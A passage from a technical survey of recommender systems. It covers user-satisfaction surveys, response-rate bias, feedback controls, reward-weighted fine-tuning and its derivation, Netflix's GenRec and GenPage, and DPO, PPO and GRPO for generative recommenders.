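Li and colleagues tested the system for seven days on 5.1% of traffic in two parts of the platform. The rate of "satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and the rate of "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. They conclude that the system delivers sustained value, but a seven-day test is too short to show that.

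The questionnaire appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. This ensures that people have seen enough to judge, but those who swipe away sooner, who may be the least satisfied, are never asked. The researchers checked the answers against behaviour and found that satisfied viewers engaged more than average and dissatisfied ones less. This generally supports the answers, but a survey is most useful when it contradicts behaviour, and an average correlation can't show which better reflects satisfaction in those cases.

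Meta uses surveys in a similar way for short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that appears in randomly chosen viewing sessions and asks users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. When the company's earlier rules for inferring interests identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time.

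Meta then trained a small model on the answers. It takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs, along with features of the user and the video, and estimates the probability that the user would give a high rating. This lets a few thousand answers a day influence the ranking of videos that nobody has been asked about. The new model's precision was 63.2%, so more than a third of the videos it identified as matches still weren't. It found 66.1% of the real matches, up from 45.4%.

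In live tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Stated interest and engagement both rose, so the change probably improved recommendations by both standards. But the test measured success partly with the same survey question whose answers Meta had trained the model to predict. A video that closely matches someone's interests can also still keep them up too late.

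Kuaishou's researchers chose their question to measure people's immediate experience, and Meta also asks about videos people have just watched. Neither survey can capture a judgement that someone reaches the next morning. Asking a day later might reflect user benefit better, but people would have forgotten many of the videos, and probably fewer would reply.

### The people who don't answer

Survey results also depend on who replies. Suppose a service surveys 1,000 viewers of a video, of whom 800 liked it and 200 didn't. If 1% of the first group and 4% of the second reply, the service gets eight positive and eight negative answers. Satisfaction appears to be 50%, although it is 80%.

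Dividing each answer by the probability of getting it, as with the weighting for exposure, would fix this if the service knew that unhappy viewers are four times as likely to reply. The eight positive answers would then count as 800 and the eight negative ones as 200. If the service knows only the overall response rate of 1.6%, it has to give every answer the same weight, and the estimate stays at 50%.

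*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* addresses this problem in a large Google system that ranks items by combining predicted survey answers with predicted engagement. TikTok researchers Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) detail a correction in *USM*. They trained one model to predict survey answers and another to predict whether a user would answer, then weighted each answer by one divided by the predicted probability that the user would answer. The number of surveys a person had answered before was one of the best predictors of whether they would answer.

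The accuracy measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On the satisfaction survey, the weighting raised AUC from 0.742 to 0.766. Among the quarter of users least likely to answer, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.855.

Even these reluctant users did answer, because the researchers needed their answers to score the predictions. The method assumes that users who don't reply feel the same as similar users who do, and no survey can check this for people who never reply. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people answer at random.

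Some evidence from outside the surveys suggests that TikTok's model helped. After the company launched it, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Any user can report or dislike a video without receiving a survey, so these figures don't depend on who answers surveys. TikTok, Meta and Kuaishou's survey-based systems are not generative recommenders, but their survey models could supply a reward for one.

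### Recommenders that read reviews

Unlike a thumbs-down, a written review can explain what was wrong with a choice. *RAGR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds reviews directly to a generative recommender's input. It converts each review into a semantic ID with the same tokenizer it uses for products, so each product in a user's history is followed by its review.

The model learns to predict both the next product and the review that the user will write about it, so it may generate a review when it should recommend a product. A final training stage therefore pairs the real next product with its review and trains the model to prefer the product. Adding reviews consistently improved the accuracy of existing generative recommenders on three Amazon datasets, for beauty, sports and toys.

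The reviews add information about past purchases to the model's input, but they don't change which purchases it is trained to predict. Suppose someone buys a blender and writes that it broke within a week. The model still learns to predict that blender from the purchases before it, just as it would after a good review. The final stage even treats the blender as the preferred output. The review may help this customer, because the model could learn that people who complain about a blender tend to buy a different brand next. But the model will still recommend the blender to other people with similar histories.

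The model's review predictions could help with this. Before recommending the blender, a service could use the model to predict the customer's review, and hold the blender back if the predicted review was a complaint. Zhang and colleagues use review prediction only to improve the model's representation of the sequence.

Amazon's datasets consist of reviews, so every product in a user's history comes with one. In a live shop, most purchases have no review, and a complaint may arrive after the customer has bought several other things. It is unclear how much of the improvement would remain under those conditions. The tokenizer may also lose important details because it was trained on product descriptions. For example, it might be better at capturing that a review is about a blender's motor than at capturing whether the motor worked.

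### What a "not interested" button changes

Feedback buttons let people object without writing anything. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) announced buttons labelled "Show more" and "Show less", later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". In a technical post, Meta (2022) contrasted the buttons' direct but much scarcer feedback with likes and other interactions, which produce billions of examples but reveal preferences only indirectly.

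Many recommenders treat a press of such a button as one more piece of evidence, though people may assume it works like an instruction. TikTok's survey model, for example, multiplies each predicted response by a weight and adds the result to the video's other scores, such as the predicted chance of a like. Suppose a video scores 1.0 on everything else, its nearest rival has a final score of 0.9, and the user has a 30% predicted chance of disliking the video. A weight of −0.5 lowers the video's score to 0.85, which puts it below the rival, but a weight of −0.2 lowers it only to 0.94, so the video stays on top. The same user feedback can therefore change the ranking or leave it as it was, depending on the weight the company chose.

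Comparing a feed before and after someone presses "not interested" can overstate the button's effect, because people tend to press it when a topic is at its peak, and the topic might have faded anyway. Suppose cooking videos make up 20% of some people's feeds when they press the button and 12% a week later, a drop of eight percentage points. If cooking also fell from 20% to 14% for similar people who didn't press it, the button's effect was only two points. Trattner calls for tests of this kind, with a suitable baseline, and for checks on whether excluded topics return early.

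A company could get the most reliable answer by ignoring a random share of button presses for a week, but it would also be disregarding what those users had asked for.

### Wishes stated in words

More recently, platforms have begun to let people describe what they want. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* reports that Meta's social network Threads introduced a tool called "Dear Algo" in February 2026 and added "Your Algo" in June. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook followed in October with a chatbot prompt for adding or removing interests. Users can also edit a list of interests Facebook has inferred from their activity.

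Users can express distinctions in a sentence that they can't express with a button. Someone might want to keep seeing their local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos, a request that involves the source, subject and style of coverage. Trattner reports that Facebook uses large language models to interpret such requests and may change its recommendations within the same session, but combines the requests with its existing signals.

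Those signals can gradually cancel a user's request not to see a topic. For example, a recommender might subtract 2 from a topic's score when a user makes that request and add 0.3 each time the user watches a video about the topic. The request would cut the topic's odds of appearing to about 14% of what they were, but some videos about it would still appear. If the user watched seven of them, the score would be slightly higher than before the request.

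A generative recommender trained only to imitate users can fail to follow their requests, even if engineers add those requests to the users' histories as text. The next-item loss would teach the model to predict what people did after making such requests, even when that differed from what they asked for. If 40% of the next plays after requests for less celebrity gossip were gossip videos, the model would learn to give gossip a probability of 40% after such a request. To make the model follow requests, its developers would need to reward it for doing so or filter its output.

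### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Someone who asks for fewer gossip videos and then watches the next one may have changed their mind, or may have asked because they find such videos hard to resist.

Trattner argues that an explicit removal or pause should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, and that reading one related article shouldn't end it. The effect of a softer request to see less of something could still adapt to behaviour. Trattner also distinguishes removing an interest from resetting the whole feed. Instagram starts learning from behaviour again after a reset, which may suit someone who wants a fresh start, but a person who has removed one topic may expect it to stay removed.

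Services have reason to give behaviour some weight, because people forget old instructions and their requests can be as aspirational as survey answers. A person who asks for documentaries and then skips 20 of them has given the service good reason to show fewer. Facebook's approach to new interests allows for this. Meta gives an added topic extra weight only for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). After that, behaviour presumably has more influence on whether the topic stays.

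This reasoning is much weaker for removals. Users have to decide to skip a documentary, but they may watch a gossip video without deciding to if it starts by itself. If a user asked for the removal because they struggle with self-control, watching the video is a symptom of that struggle and doesn't show that the request was a mistake. So a service could reasonably let requests for more of something fade but keep removals in force until the user reverses them. Searching for the topic would be better evidence of a change of mind than watching a recommended video, but even then the service could ask before lifting the removal.

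The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main ways users can influence their recommendations, and the largest platforms must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. In 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which recommend that feedback should have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms comply with the Act.

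## Weighting logged choices by how well they turned out

Once a service has a reward for each logged choice, the simplest way to use it is reward-weighted fine-tuning, which keeps training the model on the log but gives more weight to choices that turned out well. For example, if one viewer plays a thriller and another with the same history plays a drama, and only the second is glad they did, both plays stay in the training data, but the drama has more influence on the model.

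Engineers then have to decide how much more a good choice should count. In their March 2026 paper, Chidambaram and colleagues multiply the next-item loss for each choice by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ (lambda) is the temperature, a positive number that engineers set. If the reward is a rating from 1 to 5, a five-star choice counts about 55 times as much as a one-star choice when λ = 1, and about 3,000 times as much when λ = 0.5. When λ is very large, all choices count almost equally and the method is nearly the same as imitation.

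Peters and Schaal used the same weights for a control problem in 2007. Chidambaram and colleagues add tests on a generative recommender and an analysis of noisy rewards.

### Where the exponential comes from

The new policy should earn a high average reward, but it should also stay close to the log, because the log holds the only evidence about what people like. As before, let q(a) be item a's share of the logged choices among users with the same history, and p(a) the probability the new policy gives it. If r(a) is the item's reward, the policy should maximise

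Σ p(a) r(a) − λ Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

The first part is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the log, multiplied by λ, so a larger λ makes it more costly to depart from what users did. (Chidambaram and colleagues start from a fixed limit on the divergence, which leads to a solution of the same form.)

To find the best policy, define

p\*(a) = q(a) exp(r(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of q(a) exp(r(a)/λ) over all items, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = λ ln(p\*(a)/q(a)) + λ ln Z. Putting this into the first expression cancels q(a) and leaves

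λ ln Z − λ Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p\*(a))

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is λ times a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*. The best policy is therefore p\*, which is the logged probability times exp(r/λ), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

Nobody can usually compute p\* directly, because q is unknown, but a model can learn it from the log. If m(a) is the model's probability for item a, bringing the model as close as possible to p\* means maximising Σ p\*(a) ln m(a), which is proportional to

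Σ q(a) exp(r(a)/λ) ln m(a)

Item a already appears in the log with frequency q(a), so averaging over logged choices supplies that factor automatically. For N logged choices, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ exp(rᵢ/λ) ln m(aᵢ | historyᵢ)

This is the ordinary next-item loss with a weight on each example. It needs no propensities, no reward model and no new recommendations during training.

The last step drops Z, which differs from one history to another. This leaves the best policy for each history unchanged but alters how much weight each history gets in training. Someone who gives everything five stars has about 7 times the influence of someone who gives everything three at λ = 1, and 55 times at λ = 0.5, even though neither person's ratings indicate which of their choices was better. A model that could fit every history perfectly would be unaffected, but real models share parameters between users,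 so generous raters probably gain some influence over everyone's recommendations.

### Linear weights

A simpler option is to multiply the loss by the reward itself. In *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* (2022), Liang and Vlassis derived both linear and exponential weights. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2025), Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues used linear weights to train question-answering systems to ask for clarification.

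Linear weights come from a lower bound on the new policy's value. That value is Σ q(a) r(a) × p(a)/q(a), and any positive number u is at least 1 + ln u. If no reward is negative, the value is therefore at least

Σ q(a) r(a) (1 + ln(p(a)/q(a)))

Maximising this bound is the same as minimising the next-item loss weighted by r, and the best policy is proportional to q(a) r(a). The bound is exact only when the new policy equals the logging policy. If the new policy makes an item five times as likely as the logging policy did, the true factor is 5, but the bound uses 1 + ln 5, about 2.6. The bound therefore underestimates the value of large changes, and Mukherjee and colleagues expect it to be loose in practice.

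The resulting policy stays close to the logged choices. With ratings from 1 to 5, linear weighting can multiply one item's odds against another by at most five, so an item that users chose more than five times as often stays ahead. Under exponential weighting, an item chosen 1/k as often as another overtakes it when its reward is more than λ ln k higher. For an item chosen a tenth as often, that is 2.3 stars at λ = 1 and 1.2 stars at λ = 0.5.

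Linear weights also depend on where the reward scale starts. If engineers recode the ratings as 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, one-star choices get zero weight and drop out of training. With exponential weights, the same change shrinks every weight by the same factor, so the policy stays the same.

Subtracting the average reward, as Mukherjee and colleagues do in one version to reduce the variance of training, causes a more serious problem because it makes some weights negative. In the three-show example, the average logged rating is 2.9, so each play of show A, which its viewers rated 2, gets a weight of −0.9. The loss then falls without limit as A's probability approaches zero, and the probability taken from A may go to titles nobody in the group chose, which are usually worse for that group.

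Exponential weights are always positive, which avoids this problem but also means that a bad outcome never directly lowers an item's probability. A one-star play still raises that probability slightly, and it falls only when choices that turned out better raise the probabilities of other items more.

### Netflix's earlier advantage-weighted method

The advantage of a choice is its reward minus the expected reward for a user with that history. Several teams, including Liang and Vlassis, weight choices by exp(advantage/λ). When the aim is to pick one good recommendation, this expected reward is the same for every candidate, so it cancels and the best policy is still p\*.

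In the October 2025 post, Chidambaram and colleagues described Netflix's earlier method, which also used the advantage but still relied on a reward model. They acknowledged that this model did not significantly outperform simple averages, such as the mean reward other users had given a title, but argued that its estimates were good enough to tell high-reward events from low-reward ones.

By March 2026 the team had dropped both the advantage and the reward model, and weighted each choice by its observed reward. This removes the reward model as a source of error. However, the advantage subtracts each user's expected reward, and that subtraction cancels out exactly only for the ideal policy. In practice, it would have stopped users who rate generously from dominating the training.

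### The three shows again

In the log, shows A, B and C have mean ratings of 2, 4 and 5. Across the whole group, including people who didn't choose a given show, the means are 1.9, 3.4 and 2.6. The table gives the policy that each kind of weighting aims for, and that policy's average rating under each set of means.

| Weighting | A | B | C | Average, logged ratings | Average, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
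| None (imitation) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Linear | 41% | 41% | 17% | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Exponential, λ = 1 | 12% | 46% | 42% | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.5 | 1% | 29% | 70% | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Stronger weighting always scores better on the logged ratings, but the average for the whole group peaks at a λ of about 0.8 and then declines, because C mainly suits the few people who picked it.

The difference is larger if the service shows only the most likely title. At λ = 1 it shows B, the best single choice for the group, with an average of 3.4. Once λ falls below about 0.91, it shows C, with an average of 2.6. Engineers can't detect this drop from the log, because the ratings that would reveal it are missing. A moderate λ gives some protection against selection bias, but they can't use the log to work out how much they need.

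### Tests on films, books and Netflix viewing

Chidambaram and colleagues trained an HSTU model to imitate each of three public datasets, then fine-tuned it with linear or exponential weights. These are the NDCG@10 scores, again only for hidden items that the user had rated at least 4.5:

| Dataset | Items | Imitation | Linear | Exponential | Exponential vs imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 3,706 | 0.1304 | 0.1437 | 0.1465 | +12.3% |
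| MovieLens 20M | 26,744 | 0.1753 | 0.1847 | 0.1912 | +9.1% |
| Amazon Books | 695,762 | 0.0328 | 0.0349 | 0.0356 | +8.5% |

Linear and exponential weighting both beat imitation on every dataset, which PPO and DPO did not. Most of the gain comes from using weights at all. Exponential weighting beat linear weighting by only 2% to 3.5%, and it had a temperature to tune, whereas linear weighting had nothing to tune. On MovieLens 1M, exponential weighting put the hidden film in the top ten in about 415 of 1,530 test cases, against 399 for linear weighting, a gap that chance alone could produce. The MovieLens 20M result is more convincing because it rests on 40,667 cases.

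On Netflix's own data, NDCG@10 was 106% higher with exponential weights than with linear ones, and hit@10 was 98% higher. The results on the public datasets were very different, and the paper doesn't explain why. Netflix published only relative figures, and none for plain imitation on this dataset, so it is possible that linear weighting did unusually badly. This could happen if the reward scale's zero point was poorly placed.

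Liang and Vlassis found much smaller differences in an older test. They recoded 53 million ratings from the Netflix Prize competition as rewards of 0, 0.5 or 1, then measured how much reward each model's top recommendation earned when it matched the film the user had rated. Imitation and linear weighting both scored 0.060. Exponential weighting scored 0.061 at its best, but its score fell to 0.023 at a temperature of 0.001.

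They then filled in the missing ratings with a separate model, which let them score every recommendation. Imitation averaged 0.696, linear weighting 0.727 and exponential weighting 0.739 at a temperature of 0.1. By this measure, even exponential weighting at a temperature of 0.001 did slightly better than imitation, at 0.706. Liang and Vlassis warn against relying on the exact order, since it depends on the filled-in ratings.

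### Why performance peaks at a moderate temperature

In Chidambaram and colleagues' tests, every accuracy measure rose and then fell as λ increased, peaking at around 0.5 to 1.0 on all three public datasets. They take this as support for their theory that a large λ returns the policy to imitation, while a small λ makes it follow the noise in people's ratings.

The decline at small λ may have another cause. At λ = 0.1, a five-star choice would count about 22,000 times as much as a four-star one, so the model would learn almost entirely from five-star choices. On MovieLens 1M and Amazon Books, where people rate in whole stars, the test cases are also five-star choices. With unlimited data, a tiny λ would be ideal for this test however noisy the ratings were, because an item that got five stars by luck still counts as a correct answer. The scores probably fell because extreme weights discard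 most of the training data or make training unstable. Liang and Vlassis subtract a baseline from the rewards to reduce this instability.

This also suggests a comparison with plain imitation of only the highly rated choices, which the paper doesn't include. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) tested such a filter, giving positively received actions a weight of one and all others zero. It improved the estimated results for whole sessions, though less than reinforcement learning did. Mukherjee and colleagues found that linear weighting clearly beat fine-tuning on only the most rewarding conversations, which they attribute to the information a filter discards. Graded weights may well beat a filter in recommendation too, but it is unknown how much of the 8.5% to 12.3% a filter could achieve.

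### What the noise bound guarantees

Without noise, exponential weighting can't lower the average reward below that of the log. It moves probability from items with lower rewards to items with higher ones, as in the three-show example. But people's ratings are noisy, so Chidambaram and colleagues also prove a result for that case. If σ measures the size of the noise and there are n items, then with probability at least 1 − δ

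new value ≥ logged value − 2σ√(2 ln(2n/δ))

The proof has three steps. First, with probability at least 1 − δ, every item's observed reward is within ε = σ√(2 ln(2n/δ)) of its true reward. Second, the weighted policy maximises observed reward minus a penalty for departing from the log. Matching the log incurs no penalty, so the weighted policy's average observed reward must be at least as high as the log's. Third, each policy's average true reward is within ε of its average observed reward, so the weighted policy's average true reward can be at most 2ε below the log's.

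This limits how much the weighting can lose and promises no gain. The limit is also very weak. MovieLens 20M has 26,744 films. If ratings typically vary by one star (σ = 1) and δ is 0.05, the permitted loss is

2 × √(2 ln(2 × 26,744/0.05)) ≈ 10.5

Ratings run from 1 to 5, so no policy can lose more than 4 stars, and the guarantee rules nothing out. σ would have to be below 0.1 for the guarantee to limit the loss to one star.

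Even for a catalogue of a few thousand items, the bound is larger than the whole rating scale. It grows only slowly with the size of the catalogue, as Chidambaram and colleagues emphasise. For the 695,762 titles in Amazon Books it is 11.7, barely higher than for MovieLens.

A second version of the bound includes the temperature, λ. If rewards run from 0 to R, the loss is at most R(exp(2ε/λ) − 1), which shrinks as λ grows. With the same numbers and the ratings recoded as 0 to 4, the bound guarantees a loss of at most one star only if λ is at least about 47. At that temperature the three shows would get 59%, 31% and 10%, almost exactly their shares in the log. A λ of 0.5 to 1 worked best in the tests. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be very loose and recommend choosing λ by experiment.

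The proof also assumes that every item has some probability of appearing in the log for each history, and that its noisy reward is known. In a real log, most long histories occur only once and are followed by a single choice. The model has to estimate the rest from other users' data, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in those estimates.

### A bonus for divisive titles

Noise causes a systematic error as well as a random one, because the average of an exponential is higher than the exponential of the average. Suppose an item's ratings follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that each rating is r = μ + σz, where z is a standard normal variable. Its average weight is exp(μ/λ) times the average of exp(σz/λ). The bell curve for z is proportional to exp(−z²/2), and completing the square gives

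σz/λ − z²/2 = σ²/(2λ²) − (z − σ/λ)²/2

The last term describes the same bell curve moved to the right, which still has a total area of one. What remains is exp(σ²/(2λ²)), so

average weight = exp((μ + σ²/(2λ))/λ)

Training therefore treats the item as if its reward were μ + σ²/(2λ). With a standard deviation of one star, the second term adds half a star at λ = 1 and a full star at λ = 0.5.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of objective risk-seeking. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) gives a similar formula, the mean plus a multiple of the variance, as an approximation for rewards that don't follow a bell curve. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) warns that seeking risk is not guaranteed to raise the average reward.

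The effect remains when ratings are capped at five stars. Suppose two titles have equal numbers of plays. Everyone rates the drama 4, while half the viewers rate the satire 5 and half rate it 2, so the drama averages 4 and the satire 3.5. Linear weighting gives the drama 53% of the total weight and the satire 47%. Exponential weighting gives the satire 59% at λ = 1 and 79% at λ = 0.5.

This could be useful if users' histories reveal who will love the satire, because the model can then learn to recommend it mainly to them. If the histories don't reveal it, or if people's ratings vary only with their mood, the model will favour titles with erratic ratings over titles that reliably please. Engineers could average the ratings of similar users before applying the exponential, but that average would be a simple reward model, which the method was designed to avoid. Linear weighting doesn't have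 this bias, because the average of its weights is the average reward. In this respect it is more robust to noise than exponential weighting, although Chidambaram and colleagues describe it as less robust.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Exponential weighting doesn't use a learned reward model, which is why the paper says it cannot reward hack. But observed rewards can also be wrong, and weighting amplifies their errors. If a measure overstates a title's benefit by one point, the title's weight is 2.7 times too high at λ = 1 and 7.4 times too high at λ = 0.5.

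Suppose a service scores the three shows by watch time, and people binge on A but later regret it. A gets a reward of 5, B gets 4 and C gets 2. At λ = 1, A's share of recommendations rises from 60% to 84%, and the average rating viewers later give their recommendations falls from 2.9 to 2.3. Plain imitation would have served them better, because it gives no extra weight to a binge they regret.

The choice of reward matters more on a streaming service than in these tests. Every MovieLens entry has a rating, but most plays on a service like Netflix don't, so engineers have to derive most of the weights from user behaviour.

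Chidambaram and colleagues also extend the method to sequences, giving every choice a weight based on its sequence's total reward. A poorly rated choice can therefore get a high weight if the other choices in its sequence were rated well. Suppose one session has ratings of 5, 5 and 1, which total 11, and another has three 3s, which total 9. At λ = 1, the one-star choice counts about seven times as much as each three-star choice.

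### Items the log doesn't contain

The best policy gives each item a probability proportional to its reward weight times its share of the log, so an item with no logged plays gets a probability of zero, even if people would have liked it. A trained model will usually give such an item some probability because it resembles other items or shares tokens with them, but that probability isn't based on any observed reward for the item itself.

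The method also cannot identify a good choice when every logged choice was poor. If everyone with a certain history played the same show and gave it one star, the model still gives that show a probability of 1, because weighting only changes the probabilities of logged choices relative to each other.

Weighting also does not correct for exposure. In the earlier example of two new titles, one had 84% of the plays because the service showed it to far more users. If viewers like both equally, exponential weighting leaves those shares unchanged at any temperature. At λ = 1, the second title would need a rating 1.7 stars higher to match the first title's share.

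### Weighted losses at JD.com and Netflix

Companies use weighted losses in production, but the weights don't always measure how a choice turned out. *OxygenREC-v2* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative recommender at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. Its first training stage discards items that users only saw, and weights orders most heavily, then additions to the shopping cart, then clicks. The model also receives the type of behaviour as an input, so the company can request items people are likely to order, not just click.

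In live tests, the new system raised the rate at which users went on to buy by 1.6% to 4.4% and the value of sales by 2.8% to 6.8%, compared with its predecessor. These gains also reflect a further training stage. An order is better evidence of interest than a click, but these weights don't account for what happens after the purchase, so a blender that breaks within a week counts as much as one that lasts for years.

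Netflix's GenRec multiplies the ranking loss for each example by a weight that combines the outputs of several reward models. Some of these models estimate whether a type of engagement tends to precede good long-term outcomes. Others rebalance the mix between films, games, live events and podcasts, or between new and older titles, to meet business goals. A play can therefore get a high weight because the member valued it or because Netflix wants to show more of that type of content. Li and colleagues don't give the formula for the weights. Reinforcement learning gave further gains in their early experiments, but they chose weighting because it was simpler, more stable and cheaper.

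Before the live test, GenRec ranked titles about 1.6% better than Netflix's existing ranker, using about a fortieth as many labelled examples in its final training phase. In the live test, the core metric rose by 0.006%, which is statistically significant at Netflix's scale. That rise is weak evidence of what the weighting contributed, because GenRec also differed from the old ranker in its architecture, inputs and training data, and Li and colleagues don't report results for a version without the weighting.

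### How GenPage uses bad outcomes

GenPage, which generates Netflix's homepage, can learn directly from bad outcomes. Netflix's reward system gives a positive number to a title the member enjoyed and a negative one to a title they abandoned, and each row's reward combines those of its titles. Wang and colleagues turn the sign of each reward into a yes-or-no label and its size into a weight. After the imitation stage, they train the model to predict the labels, a method they call weighted binary classification. For a title with predicted probability s, label y (1 or 0) and weight w, the loss is

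−w [y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)]

Training therefore lowers the score of an abandoned title. This avoids the problem with negative weights because each title has a separate yes-or-no probability. Lowering one doesn't automatically raise the others, and the loss can't fall below zero.

If a title's good outcomes have total weight G and its bad outcomes have total weight B, the loss is lowest when the model's score is s = G/(G + B). Wang and colleagues interpret the score as an estimate of the title's value, but ranking titles by this ratio can give a different order than ranking them by average reward. For example, a title with no bad outcomes scores 1, even if people liked it only mildly.

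Training also includes randomly chosen titles as extra negative examples. In this invented example, each title gets random negatives with a total weight of 10.

| Title | Outcomes | Average reward | Score without random negatives | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular favourite | 90 at +5, 10 at −1 | 4.4 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mild crowd-pleaser | 100 at +0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Niche title | 1 at +5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

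The random negatives put the favourite back above the crowd-pleaser. They also limit how much one lucky result can influence the model. Wang and colleagues use them for this second purpose, and describe the effect as a mild pessimism that amounts to a preference for popular titles. This guards against noise, but an excellent niche title is unlikely to be shown often enough to establish its quality.

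The imitation stage still helps. When Wang and colleagues skipped it, the model ranked a title with a bad outcome above one with a good outcome in about 9% of pairs, compared with 8% when they included it. They consider this a large difference for a mature system.

The 14-day live test compared five versions of GenPage with Netflix's existing homepage. The versions used different amounts of random negatives and different filters on the training pages. All five raised the core engagement metric, the best by 0.24% (95% confidence interval 0.17% to 0.30%). The similar results suggest that the gain doesn't depend on those differences. But no version used imitation alone, so the test can't separate the effect of the weighted classification from that of replacing several specialised models with one.

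The mix of titles on members' homepages also shifted in ways Netflix hadn't intended, including the balance between new and established titles, between series and films, and between titles with higher and lower engagement quality. Wang and colleagues suspect that GenPage personalises more precisely than the old system and so exposes where the reward system doesn't match what they want. They don't consider the shifts necessarily harmful and plan to investigate them. Members also engaged with titles after seeing fewer of them, which could mean they found something good sooner, or that the page got better at offering what they find hard to resist.

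## Reinforcement learning and preference pairs after imitation

Reward-weighted fine-tuning learns only from choices in the log, so it can't learn whether a title suits users with a given history if none of them has played it. Reinforcement learning can also use recommendations that aren't in the log. The model generates recommendations for a user, a scoring rule or another model rates them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. But no user has responded to most of these recommendations, so the result depends on where the scores come from.

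Developers of generative recommenders have borrowed three methods from language models: direct preference optimisation (DPO), proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

### Comparing two items with DPO

DPO needs a pair of items for the same history, one preferred and one rejected. It also keeps a frozen copy of the imitating model, called the reference model. If π(a) is the current model's probability for item a and π₀(a) is the reference model's, the loss is

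L = −ln σ(β ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π₀(l)))

Here w is the preferred item, l is the rejected one, and β is a positive number that engineers set. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), turns any number into a probability.

The formula follows from the derivation of exponential weighting, where the best policy satisfied r(a) = λ ln(p\*(a)/q(a)) + λ ln Z. DPO replaces the logged distribution q with the reference model and λ with β. Subtracting one item's reward from the other's cancels Z, so the difference can be computed from the two items' probability ratios. Under a standard model of paired comparisons, people prefer w to l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)). DPO therefore needs no separate reward model once the pairs exist.

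For example, the reference model might give the preferred item, a drama, a probability of 0.2 and the rejected item, a thriller, 0.4. Training starts with both ratios at 1 and a loss of 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the drama's probability and halving the thriller's lowers the loss to 0.22. But the loss is also 0.22 if the drama falls to 0.1 and the thriller to 0.05. In that case, 45 percentage points of probability have moved to titles outside the pair, and the loss does not depend on whether those titles are any good.

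Recommendation logs rarely contain preference pairs. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes recommenders that treat the logged next item as preferred and draw the rejected item at random or from the reference model. Chidambaram and colleagues had the recommender generate two recommendations and used a learned reward model to pick the better one.

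### Scoring recommendations with PPO and GRPO

In PPO, the recommender suggests an item and a reward model scores it. Another network, the value model, predicts the score for that user, and the advantage is the actual score minus the predicted score. If the value model predicted 3, training raises the item's probability when the actual score is 4 and lowers it when the actual score is 2. Once an item's probability has risen by a set fraction, often 20%, raising it further brings no more benefit in training until the recommender generates a new batch of recommendations.

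GRPO doesn't use the value model. It generates a group of candidates for the same user and calculates each candidate's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the candidate's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Kuaishou's push-notification system used the same calculation to compare videos a user had watched, whereas here the candidates come from the model, and the user has probably never seen most of them.

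In a group of 16, one candidate might match the item the user chose next and get a reward of 1, while the other 15 get 0. The average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the match has an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. Training then makes the matching item more likely and the other 15 less likely. If no candidate matches, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the model close to the one that imitation produced.

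### Two kinds of reward

These methods can train a model towards almost any reward, so the choice of reward determines whether they reduce objective mismatch. The open-source recommender MiniOneRec rewards candidates that match the logged next item, as *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes. Tan and colleagues' ReRe does the same. Kuaishou's OneRec and JD.com's GenRec (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to Netflix's GenRec) instead base the reward on a model that predicts how the user would respond.

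| System | Reward for a generated item | Does the target change? |
|---|---|---|
| MiniOneRec | A match with the logged next item, minus a penalty for wrong items ranked highly | No |
| ReRe | The same, with a slightly different penalty | No |
| OneRec | A prediction that combines clicks, viewing, likes and other responses | Yes |
| JD's GenRec | A predicted preference score, with logged clicks and orders raised to the top of the group | Partly |

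Reinforcement learning still optimises imitation when the reward is 1 for recommending the user's next logged choice and 0 otherwise. If p(a) is the probability that this choice is item a, a policy that recommends a with probability π(a) receives an average reward of Σ π(a)p(a). The best policy therefore always recommends the most likely logged choice. The sum doesn't include ratings, regret or anything else that happens after the choice.

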